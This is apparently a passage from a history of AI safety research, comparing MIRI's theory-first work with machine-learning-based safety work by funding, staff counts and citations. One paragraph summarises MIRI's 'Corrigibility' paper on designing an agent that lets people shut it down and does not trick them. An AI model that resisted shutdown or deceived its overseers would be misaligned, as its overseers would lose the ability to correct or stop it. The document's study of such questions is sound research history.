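Theory-first work has a large lead in the table, which has no figures for OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain. OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI gave the guide no figures. In 2019 MIRI spent about $3 million more than CHAI and Ought combined. Ten company researchers at $300,000 each, or 15 at $200,000, would have closed that gap. So the comparison for 2019 depends on how many safety researchers the companies employed, which their accounts do not show.

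MIRI's budget had also become a poorer measure of theory-first work. MIRI (2019) reported that a significant part of its work was now in the programming language Haskell. It also ran eight workshops that year to introduce computer scientists to AI risk, and it had hired Evan Hubinger, who planned to work on Christiano's amplification proposal. Because MIRI by then kept most of its results private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $6 million went to agent foundations. The full amount counts as theory-first funding only if everything MIRI did is classed as theory-first.

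### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, published its reasons for most of its large AI grants, though donors rarely explain their decisions in detail. These reasons show how it compared theory-first and ML-grounded work when deciding what to fund.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. To judge the work, it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, four of them on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers, as did four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's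 agenda as a whole. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund.

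All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, the main ML-grounded agenda, and were now helping to judge the main theory-first one. They did not necessarily judge it unfairly. The outside reviewers were not impressed either, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. But the advisers had already committed their careers to a different approach, and a panel of mathematical logicians might have applied another standard. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion.

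Open Philanthropy decided against the larger sum and gave MIRI $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations". It thought its own assessment could be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge work MIRI had pursued for years almost alone. It valued having some researchers who were pessimistic about standard methods. It hoped MIRI's new machine-learning agenda would turn out better, and wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in depth. Part of the grant compensated for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

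MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest so far and said it would support both research agendas over the coming year. One donor, Blake Borgeson, had recently given $300,000. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year, so most of its money came from elsewhere.

In 2017 Dewey explained in more detail his own doubts about highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's agenda that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about successors. This work aims for a complete and principled account of how an ideal system should reason and decide. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing accounts were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in designing advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he disagreed about whether the research would help prevent them.

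His main reason was that he had found no case in which researchers used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to explain or fix a problem in that system. The closest existing theory was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but that is a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI expected. He also thought more AI researchers would have taken up the approach if it were very promising.

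Based on these points, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI, assuming that they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system would not need a perfect model of human values, because a rough one would be enough for it to infer that people don't want to be killed and would like to be asked before anything drastic happens.

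Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, disputed the argument from AIXI. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used, and that the work of Shannon and Turing and Bayesian probability theory were better precedents for useful theory. Soares compared some early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which looked minor but has caused security flaws for decades. He thought a basic understanding of how a system reasons would be particularly hard to add late in its development.

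Soares and Dewey disagreed mainly over whether researchers could fill gaps in theory as they went along. Dewey expected that if the gaps were dangerous, some would probably cause failures in earlier, weaker systems, and that researchers concerned about alignment would notice. He accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. The larger the share of dangerous failures that appear only in those systems, the stronger Soares's case for doing the theory first.

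The 10 per cent chance of being useful was only one factor in how much money MIRI should get. Dewey thought most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants came from drawing more skilled researchers into the field, and that MIRI's theory did this less well than other research. But few other funders would pay for that theory, and MIRI could use extra money at once, whereas other safety projects often needed a good deal of the funder's staff time first. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

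In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom peers regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. Most of its advisers were still sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a small chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had made several other grants in AI safety by then.

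One favourable review led to a grant seven and a half times as large, or two and a half times as large per year. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's spending on theory-first work depended heavily on a few people's opinions. It also depended on MIRI's other income, because Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of the institute's annual budget. The grant would therefore grow when other donors gave more, even if Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research stayed the same.

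In February 2019 a committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI by combining its members' judgements. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition in November. The money was for research, workshops, internships and a summer programme. The basic arguments for and against MIRI had not changed.

Some other grants are labelled "MIRI" but have little to do with theory-first work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to cover the living costs of programmers and other technical people while they retrained to work in AI safety. It also sent $100,000 through MIRI to the AI Impacts project for research on strategy. Counting every grant labelled "MIRI" as funding for agent foundations would include both.

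### Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, FHI and OpenAI

In August 2016, shortly before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field. It thought a centre at a major university would make it easier for students and researchers to learn about the subject and build careers on it. As far as it could tell, successful attempts to start new fields very often included creating academic centres. It also knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Russell who cared as much about the risks of advanced AI.

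Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation. According to the donors' guide, CHAI spent $1.45 million in 2018 and reached $2 million in 2019, so Open Philanthropy was slightly too optimistic about spending.

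Open Philanthropy later added smaller sums. It gave CHAI another $200,000 over two years to support graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that works with university groups, for its collaboration with CHAI.

FHI fits neither the theory-first nor the machine-learning group. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425, and Bostrom's strategic work was one of the main reasons for it. The grant also covered an earlier decision to help FHI hire a biosecurity specialist. About 60 per cent of the money was to raise FHI's reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's spending, so that it could make job offers before other grants came through. The reserve money appears in a list of AI safety grants for 2017, but it paid for no research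 that year.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made a far larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. This was almost three times what AI Impacts had expected a month earlier that the entire field would spend in 2017. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its work aimed to advance AI in general. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research.

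Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on its partnership with OpenAI rather than on what the money would buy. It thought the risks would matter most if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, perhaps within 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than an organisation that worked only on safety. Close contact with a leading laboratory would also help Open Philanthropy understand the field and respond to events that nobody could plan for ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy usually worried about supplying too much of one organisation's income, but OpenAI had other significant funding.

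Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but people with personal ties to OpenAI had helped to assess the main alternative to OpenAI's kind of research. That is a reason for caution in treating the sizes of these grants as evidence of merit.

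### How much difference does the OpenAI grant make?

Between 2016 and 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $6.90 million in general support. It also awarded CHAI $5.56 million when the center launched, and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI's share of these grants depends almost entirely on how much of the OpenAI grant counts as safety funding. Open Philanthropy did not estimate this proportion, so the one-tenth used in the table is only an illustration.

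| How much of the OpenAI grant counts | ML-grounded total | MIRI total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ($30 million) | $35.56 million | $6.90 million | 16% |
| A tenth ($3 million) | $8.56 million | $6.90 million | 45% |
| None of it | $5.56 million | $6.90 million | 55% |

The two sides received equal funding if about 4.5 per cent of the OpenAI grant, or $1.35 million, is counted as money for machine-learning-based safety research. OpenAI had few safety researchers when the grant began, but even a small team would spend that much in three years, so leaving the grant out altogether is hard to defend.

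Most of OpenAI's work was not safety research, so counting all of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant would overstate the funding for safety. The full amount does show how much Open Philanthropy was willing to commit to a machine-learning laboratory. It was more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in general support over these years, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board.

If the OpenAI grant is left out, the additional $905,000 for CHAI and its collaboration with BERI lowers MIRI's share from 55 to 52 per cent. Open Philanthropy also made other grants to universities. According to a history of the field published in 2026, Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety in 2017 totalled $43.2 million. The OpenAI, MIRI and FHI grants account for $35.7 million, leaving about $7.5 million. If all of the remainder went to ML-grounded work, MIRI's share without OpenAI would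 fall to 35 per cent.

These shares cover only Open Philanthropy's grants, and MIRI relied on Open Philanthropy less than CHAI did. The 2017 grant gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, a third of what MIRI spent in 2018. CHAI's launch grant came to $1.11 million a year, about three-quarters of CHAI's spending. Many individual donors preferred MIRI, so counting only Open Philanthropy's grants understates the funding for theory-first work.

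### Award years and spending years

Recipients can spend a grant long after the funder announces it. For example, FLI announced $7 million in awards in 2015, more than twice what AI Impacts estimated the whole field spent that year, but the winners had hardly started work.

The table below compares the two ways of counting Open Philanthropy's general grants to MIRI, its launch grant to CHAI and its grant to OpenAI. The spending-year figures are calculated as if each recipient spent its money evenly over the grant's term, starting the month after the award.

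| $ millions | MIRI, awarded | MIRI, spent | CHAI, awarded | CHAI, spent | OpenAI, awarded | OpenAI, spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 5.56 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 3.75 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.11 | 30.00 | 7.50 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2019 | 2.65 | 2.36 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Total | 6.90 | 4.31 | 5.56 | 3.70 | 30.00 | 27.50 |

Excluding OpenAI and counting by award year, MIRI received 8 per cent of the money in 2016 and all of it in 2017 and 2019; there were no awards in 2018. Counted by spending year, its share rose steadily from 25 per cent in 2016 to 34, 53 and then 68 per cent. The award-year figures vary more because CHAI got its money in one large award, while MIRI got its money in three. Neither series is evidence that attitudes towards theory changed from year to year.

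Counting money by award or by spending makes much less difference over the whole period. Without OpenAI, MIRI's share is 55 per cent by award and 54 per cent by spending. With the whole OpenAI grant included, MIRI's share is 16 per cent by award and 12 per cent by spending, because more than a third of its money was for use after 2019, while OpenAI had only a few months of its grant left.

The 2026 history counts Open Philanthropy's money by award year. Its figure for 2015, $1.19 million, matches Open Philanthropy's contribution to FLI's programme. The history classes all of it as technical safety funding, although some of the projects the programme funded were on other subjects.

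The history's figure for 2016 is $6.56 million, the same as AI Impacts' estimate for the whole field that year. The match is probably a coincidence rather than a copying error. The grants to CHAI and MIRI add up to $6.06 million, and smaller awards could account for the remaining $0.5 million, since Open Philanthropy also supported the AI Impacts project in December 2016. AI Impacts estimated what more than 50 organisations spent, while the history added up what one funder promised.

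Open Philanthropy's large grants paid for perhaps a seventh of the field's work in 2016. MIRI and CHAI could have used only about $0.5 million of their new grants by December, and Open Philanthropy's part of the FLI money adds roughly another $0.4 million. Counting the full grants as 2016 spending would wrongly suggest that Open Philanthropy paid for the entire field that year.

The history contains one clear mistake. It gives the term of CHAI's launch grant as two years, but Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) both give five. Over two years, the grant would have been worth $2.8 million a year, nearly twice what CHAI spent in 2018. It would also have run out in the summer of 2018, leaving CHAI to find new money for all its work in 2019.

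## How many people worked on each side?

The best estimate of staff on each side is for the end of 2016, when AI Impacts put MIRI at seven research fellows and DeepMind's safety group at three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. It said OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". AI Impacts noted in a footnote that these numbers were anecdotal and that DeepMind had not confirmed them.

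AI Impacts didn't make clear whether the last range was for each company or for both together. The three companies had 4 to 7 FTE in total if it was for each, and 3.5 to 5.5 if it was for both. The spending estimate for companies implies about 5.3 people, which is closer to the midpoint of the first range (5.5) than the second (4.5), so the first reading fits better.

AI Impacts gave no staff number for universities. The $1.22 million that universities spent on technical research would have paid for about five people at $250,000 each, MIRI's spending per research fellow, or about 12 at $100,000 each, a more plausible cost for a doctoral student. With those people included, MIRI had between 27 and 45 per cent of the technical researchers and 38 per cent of the money.

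### MIRI's research team

MIRI reported its staff numbers more often than any other group. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), its research team grew from three to six during 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, while Nate Soares moved to a non-research role. In September 2016 MIRI hired Ryan Carey as an assistant research fellow, which would bring the team to seven if AI Impacts counted him.

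The five researchers MIRI named for its machine-learning agenda in August 2016 were Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Carey and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. That leaves perhaps three of the seven for agent foundations, and Yudkowsky planned to split his time between the machine-learning problems and writing.

This arrangement lasted about a year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the researchers on the machine-learning agenda had left for other projects, on good terms, and that MIRI had found the work less obviously tractable than its other research. MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and the engineers Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set a goal of adding about ten research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It had previously planned to level off at 13 to 17.

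MIRI came close to the goal. At the end of 2019 it had eight more research staff than two years earlier, and a ninth, due to start in February 2020, would bring the team to 20. That implies 11 people at the end of 2017 and 19 at the end of 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) named three additions in 2018, which gives 14 at the end of that year.

| End of year | MIRI research team | Source of the number |
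|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | MIRI's count |
| 2015 | 6 | MIRI's count |
| 2016 | 7 | AI Impacts, research fellows only |
| 2017 | 11 | Worked back from MIRI's 2019 total |
| 2018 | 14 | The 2017 figure plus three additions |
| 2019 | 19 | MIRI's 2019 total, less the person starting in 2020 |

Part of the rise in 2017 is probably due to a change in definition. The 2016 figure covers research fellows, while the later figures cover all research staff, including engineers and, in 2019, one person on a six-month trial.

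Most of the growth after 2017 was outside agent foundations. MIRI was still hiring for that programme, but "at a much slower pace" than for engineering jobs (MIRI 2018). In its review of 2018, MIRI credited its public agent foundations results to four of its staff researchers (Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen) and to interns, contractors and associates. Others may have done work that MIRI kept private, but a strict count of MIRI's theory-first researchers in 2018 could be as low as four or five, fewer than the whole team had at the end of 2015.

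### Eighteen staff or thirty?

The 2019 edition of the annual guide for donors put MIRI's spending at $6 million. A reader commented that this seemed high for 18 staff, at about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, or $200,000 each.

The reader didn't explain where the 18 came from, but it is close to the 19 researchers and engineers MIRI had at the time. The other 11 people presumably worked in operations and other support. Both numbers can therefore be roughly right, but they aren't interchangeable.

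A year-end count also includes people who worked for only part of the year. MIRI added eight staff in 2019, and its chief operating officer said their start dates centred on the middle of the year. If nobody left, MIRI had 22 staff at the start of 2019 and averaged 26 over the year. The research team averaged about 16.5.

MIRI did not publish how many of its research staff were engineers. Most of the planned hires were engineers, so a high estimate is nine. That counts the two from 2017 and everyone added since except Evan Hubinger, a researcher. The table uses both the guide's $6 million and the chief operating officer's lower limit of $5.5 million.

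| Who counts as staff in 2019 | Number | Cost per head at $6 million | Cost per head at $5.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's figure | 18 | $333,000 | $306,000 |
| Everyone, end of year | 30 | $200,000 | $183,000 |
| Everyone, average over the year | 26 | $231,000 | $212,000 |
| Researchers and engineers, end of year | 19 | $316,000 | $289,000 |
| Researchers and engineers, average over the year | 16.5 | $364,000 | $333,000 |
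| Researchers only, if nine were engineers | 10 | $600,000 | $550,000 |

None of these figures is a salary. The reader first used MIRI's plans for 2020 to estimate average pay at $182,000. The chief operating officer pointed out that the total included interns, contractors and people MIRI had not yet hired. The reader then lowered the estimate to $142,000, which the chief operating officer agreed was reasonably good. With 19 research staff and 11 others, the same plans imply about $160,000 for each researcher or engineer and $120,000 for each of the others.

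The fairest way to compare MIRI with a company is by cost per researcher or engineer, because AI Impacts' figure of $300,000 per company researcher also included overheads. In 2019 MIRI spent about as much per researcher or engineer as AI Impacts had assumed for the companies. Some individual researchers at non-profits do cost far less than those at companies, but this wasn't true of MIRI's budget as a whole.

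### Who counts as one researcher?

MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of about 2.5 months each, so they add nine people to a headcount but about 1.9 full-time equivalents (FTE). MIRI's research team of 14 does not include them.

Staff counts that leave out interns, associates and external collaborators can miss a lot of work. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the best-known paper that MIRI supported in 2019, had five authors. According to MIRI, Hubinger was an intern there and three others were external collaborators, so Garrabrant was the only author on its permanent research staff. MIRI also had research associates, including Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong. Ramana Kumar, another associate, was based at DeepMind, so adding up the two organisations' lists could count him twice.

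CHAI's staff is hard to count mainly because of its doctoral students. A student may spend five years on a thesis that is only partly about safety, and she won't appear in CHAI's budget if her university or an outside fellowship pays for her. CHAI's $2 million for 2019 would pay for eight people at $250,000 each or 20 at $100,000. The same calculation for 2018 gives 6 to 15 people. A later count from CHAI's website, for the years after 2019, gave a best guess of 25 researchers and a range of 5 to 50. The range was wide partly because the person counting doubted that all the students and interns worked there full time.

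Safety researchers at the companies are hard to identify, so AI Impacts' method of asking how individuals spent their time depends on good informants. A Google Brain engineer described meeting company researchers who worked on topics such as interpretability, robustness and safe exploration out of concern about long-term risk, but who belonged to no safety team. Counting only safety teams would miss these researchers, while counting everyone who worked on robustness would include many people without that concern.

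Staff counts leave out independent researchers. Rafe Kennedy, for example, worked independently on existential risk before MIRI hired him in 2019. Hiring him added one to MIRI's staff, but he was already in the field.

### AI Watch

The largest public list of people in the field is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building in October 2017. It records people, organisations, and the positions people hold at them. Contributors gather entries from archived team pages, LinkedIn and blog posts, according to the site's code repository, *AI Watch and Org Watch* (riceissa).

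In June 2024, Rice's *AI Watch* listed 363 people under OpenAI, 185 under MIRI, 122 under CHAI, 91 under DeepMind and 71 under FHI. These totals include everyone with a recorded connection to the organization at any time, so they are not headcounts. MIRI's list includes the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, FLI's includes the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, and CHAI's includes Berkeley philosophers.

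Rice had no firm rules for inclusion. The site usually includes people who have published something original on AI safety, but it also includes office managers at safety organisations. For a company trying to build advanced AI, Rice tries to add only the safety staff, but adds everyone if the safety staff can't be identified. This probably explains much of OpenAI's total, and the figures for OpenAI and DeepMind may therefore follow different rules.

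The site also can't show who worked where at the end of 2019. Its database contains 9,061 positions, including jobs outside AI safety. About 12 per cent have no start date and 68 per cent have no end date. A missing end date may mean that someone still has the job, or that nobody recorded when they left. More than 98 per cent of the positions have no subject, so the database can't separate technical researchers from policy or office staff. It also contains duplicates, such as Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes on CHAI's list, who are almost certainly the same person. Rice said that the people missing from the site were mostly independent researchers, former staff and interns.

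AI Watch is more useful for finding names and checking affiliations than for counting people. Getting yearly totals would mean starting from its lists and using archived team pages to find out when each person worked at each organization.

### The companies and CHAI at the end of 2019

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain published no regular counts of their safety researchers after 2016, so evidence of their growth comes mainly from individual cases. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes Daniel Ziegler, a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. In January 2018 he decided to join an AI safety team as a research engineer and talked to Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's. On Amodei's advice, he studied deep reinforcement learning full-time for about six weeks. Rice lists him under OpenAI. OpenAI therefore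 had a safety team by early 2018, but its size is unknown.

At least eight safety researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2019. Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell were at OpenAI, and Tom Everitt, Jonathan Uesato, Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna were at DeepMind. These are only the best-known people, and the real number was probably a good deal higher. This comparison of the two sides assumes that all of MIRI's research team was theory-first and that Ought, which spent $1 million, had four researchers at $250,000 each.

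| End of 2019 | Low estimate for ML-grounded groups | High estimate for CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 8 | 20 |
| Ought | 4 | 4 |
| Companies, minimum | 8 | 8 |
| ML-grounded total | 20 | 32 |
| MIRI | 19 | 19 |

Even the low estimate, which leaves out Google Brain and every university except Berkeley, puts the ML-grounded groups slightly ahead. By the end of 2019 these groups probably had more researchers than MIRI, and perhaps several times as many as worked on agent foundations. But if the companies employed only eight safety researchers, and each cost $300,000, MIRI still spent more.

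### Researchers who changed sides

AI Impacts did not name the researchers who had left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI by the end of 2016, but the lists in AI Watch suggest who some of them were. Rice lists Leike under MIRI, FHI and DeepMind; Krakovna under MIRI, FLI and DeepMind; and Christiano under MIRI, FHI and OpenAI. Some of these entries may record only advisory or part-time roles, and the lists don't show when people moved.

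The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes Leike as a research associate when he presented a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein that year. Most of DeepMind's safety staff arrived at the end of 2016, so he probably moved there within months of that presentation. Christiano was at OpenAI by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to him. Miles Brundage went from FHI to OpenAI, but he worked on policy, so his move doesn't affect the count of technical researchers.

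Moves like these raise company spending more than they raise research effort. If a researcher costs a non-profit $30,000 a year and a company $300,000, her move to the company raises estimated safety spending by $270,000 but leaves the number of researchers unchanged. Three such moves would add $810,000, about half of what AI Impacts estimated the companies spent in 2016.

That tenfold difference is the extreme case. MIRI's average cost per research fellow was $250,000, so a fellow who cost that much and left for DeepMind would add only $50,000 to spending. If MIRI then used its savings to hire a replacement, the field would gain a researcher. AI Impacts also thought the same person could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the extra spending would not be misleading.

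When a researcher moves from one side to the other, the comparison between the sides changes but the field's total does not. With seven researchers at MIRI and five at the companies, one move from MIRI to a company makes it six each and lowers MIRI's share from 58 to 50 per cent.

People also moved the other way, from OpenAI to MIRI. In 2019 MIRI hired Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern, and Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at OpenAI on a program that played the video game Dota 2. That program was not safety research, so Schlatter's move probably did add a person to the field.

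## Whose papers were cited, and by whom?

Papers are easier to sort than budgets or people, because each has named authors, a date and a text that anyone can read. The fullest list for these years is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020), which includes a work only if concern about transformative AI motivated it. It lists about 930 works. About 360 of them are papers, books and reports that 17 organisations with a stated interest in the subject produced between 2016 and 2020, and Riedel and Deibel aimed to include nearly everything in this group. The other 570 or so are older, come from elsewhere, or are blog posts and similar web pages, and coverage of these has large gaps.

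The database separates technical safety from "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. It counts agent foundations, robustness and Christiano's amplification proposal all as technical, so comparing theory-first with ML-based papers means sorting them by hand or comparing organisations instead. Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI, which spent about three times as much as CHAI in 2019, was not among them.

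| Technical safety works in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| From any organisation | 92 | 82 |
| From any organisation, including blog posts and other web pages | 125 | 161 |

The compilers could not explain the fall in formal papers in 2020, but suggested the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and delays in hearing about new work as possible causes. Because the fall made them doubt their data, they did not examine how each organisation's output changed from year to year.

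Two of their conventions affect MIRI in particular. Their analysis starts in 2016, by which time MIRI had already published its agenda and several supporting papers. They also date a paper by its formal publication, even if it was already public as a preprint (a version posted online before peer review). *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but counts as a 2020 work, so a count of papers from 2016 to 2019 would miss it. The convention can also help MIRI, since the compilers' list of review articles dates its 2014 agenda to 2017.

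### Dividing the credit

Many safety papers have authors at more than one organisation. Riedel and Deibel divided each paper's citations equally among the organisations credited with it. An organisation's fractional citation score, *F*, is the sum of these shares over all its papers:

*F* = Σ *c*ₚ / *n*ₚ

Here *c*ₚ is the number of citations paper *p* has received, and *n*ₚ is the number of organisations that share credit for it. Suppose an organisation has one paper of its own with 60 citations, and is one of four organisations behind another paper with 400. Its score is 60/1 + 400/4 = 160.

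The compilers generally credited an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. They knew that organisations rarely contributed equally to a joint paper, but working out the real shares would have taken too long. They collected citation counts from Google Scholar with an automatic tool and corrected by hand the few cases where it had picked up the wrong paper.

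The list of organisations affects the counts as much as the formula does. *Concrete Problems* had authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the four, only OpenAI is among the database's 17 organisations, as Berkeley's CHAI did not yet exist when the paper came out. If the paper had 1,000 citations, dividing them equally among the four would give OpenAI 250, while dividing them only among listed organisations would give OpenAI all 1,000 and Google none.

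### When one paper makes the total

Riedel and Deibel charted the organisations' citation totals. The totals were so unequal that they had to draw some of the charts a second time, enlarged, to make the smaller organisations visible. Differences that large can come from very few papers.

The invented Harbour Lab, for example, had 400 citations for ten papers, while the Hill Institute had 90 citations for 16. Suppose that one of Harbour's papers has 310 citations and the other nine have 10 each. That paper accounts for 78 per cent of Harbour's total, and without it Harbour has 90 citations, the same as Hill. If the two groups had written that paper together, each would have a fractional score of 245.

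The median, the citation count of the middle paper when all are ranked, is less affected by one highly cited paper. Harbour's median is 10 citations whether or not the famous paper is included. Hill's papers average fewer than six, so Harbour's typical paper gets more attention, but by a much smaller ratio than 400 to 90. A comparison of organisations should therefore give the median and the total without the top paper alongside the full total.

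A real example of this in the database is Hendrycks and Dietterich's robustness benchmark, which would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. When the compilers added it, it could change the ranking of papers but not of organisations, because the organisation totals include only papers backed by at least one of the 17 organisations. The less cited *AugMix* does count towards DeepMind's total.

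Riedel and Deibel warned that borderline papers like these have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. They advised readers to go down the ranking and skip papers that seemed to them insufficiently devoted to TAI safety. They also had a low opinion of citation counts in general, which they thought show at best how much people discuss a paper. They compared this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones.

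### Two pairs of papers

Comparing individual papers avoids some of the problems with citation totals. The papers should be close in age, since older papers have had more time to be cited.

*Concrete Problems* and *Logical Induction* are a good match in age. Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems* on 22 June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and Garrabrant and colleagues posted *Logical Induction* on 12 September that year. By the end of 2019, each paper had been public for between three and four years.

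Google Scholar lists many times more citations for *Concrete Problems* than for *Logical Induction*, partly because it is useful to more people. Researchers working on any of its five problems can cite it in an introduction to explain why the problem matters. They have little reason to cite *Logical Induction* unless they work on reasoning under logical uncertainty or something close to it. In the 2018 edition of the annual guide for donors, its author complained that the field's growth had attracted a lot of poor work, including many papers that amounted to using machine learning to learn ethics, and thought such papers might raise the citation count of *Concrete Problems* while using up scarce funding.

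The two papers in the second pair are closer in subject than in publication date. MIRI's *Corrigibility* (2015) is about how to design an agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't trick them into doing so. Nate Soares and his co-authors, one of whom worked at FHI, analysed possible designs mathematically, found that none met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also wanted people to be able to steer a system's behaviour, but they built and tested one. Their learning program had no access to a reward written by a designer. Instead, people without special expertise watched pairs of short clips of its behaviour and chose the better one in each pair. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the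 predicted chance that a person prefers A is

*e*^*R*ᴬ / (*e*^*R*ᴬ + *e*^*R*ᴮ).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73 per cent. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Meanwhile, the learning program is trained to get higher scores, which serve as its reward. The method solved complex tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot movement, with human feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment.

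By the end of 2019, *Corrigibility* had been out for about five years, roughly twice as long as the 2017 paper. Dividing each paper's citation count by its age is a simple way to correct for this, but papers are rarely cited at a steady rate.

The choice of final date matters more. A reader can get a count for the end of 2019 by filtering a paper's list of citing works in Google Scholar to those from 2019 or earlier. This count will be slightly too low, because a work that circulated as a preprint in 2019 and came out in a journal in 2020 may carry the later date. Riedel and Deibel's data cannot be cut off at 2019, because their tool recorded only totals, without the dates of the citations. But they collected the totals around December 2020, so their data are a better guide to attention in this period than totals collected now.

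### A success that came after 2019

The problem with a present-day citation count is clearest for the paper by Christiano and colleagues. Companies later used the same procedure to train language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard way to make language models follow instructions.

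The 2026 history of the field tracked this growth by counting papers on arXiv, the preprint site where most machine-learning researchers post their work. One search covered titles and abstracts that mentioned RLHF, reward models or related terms, including terms for newer methods that learn from preferences. Another combined many phrases specific to AI safety and counted each matching paper once.

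| arXiv papers by year | Matching the human-feedback search | Matching the general safety search |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
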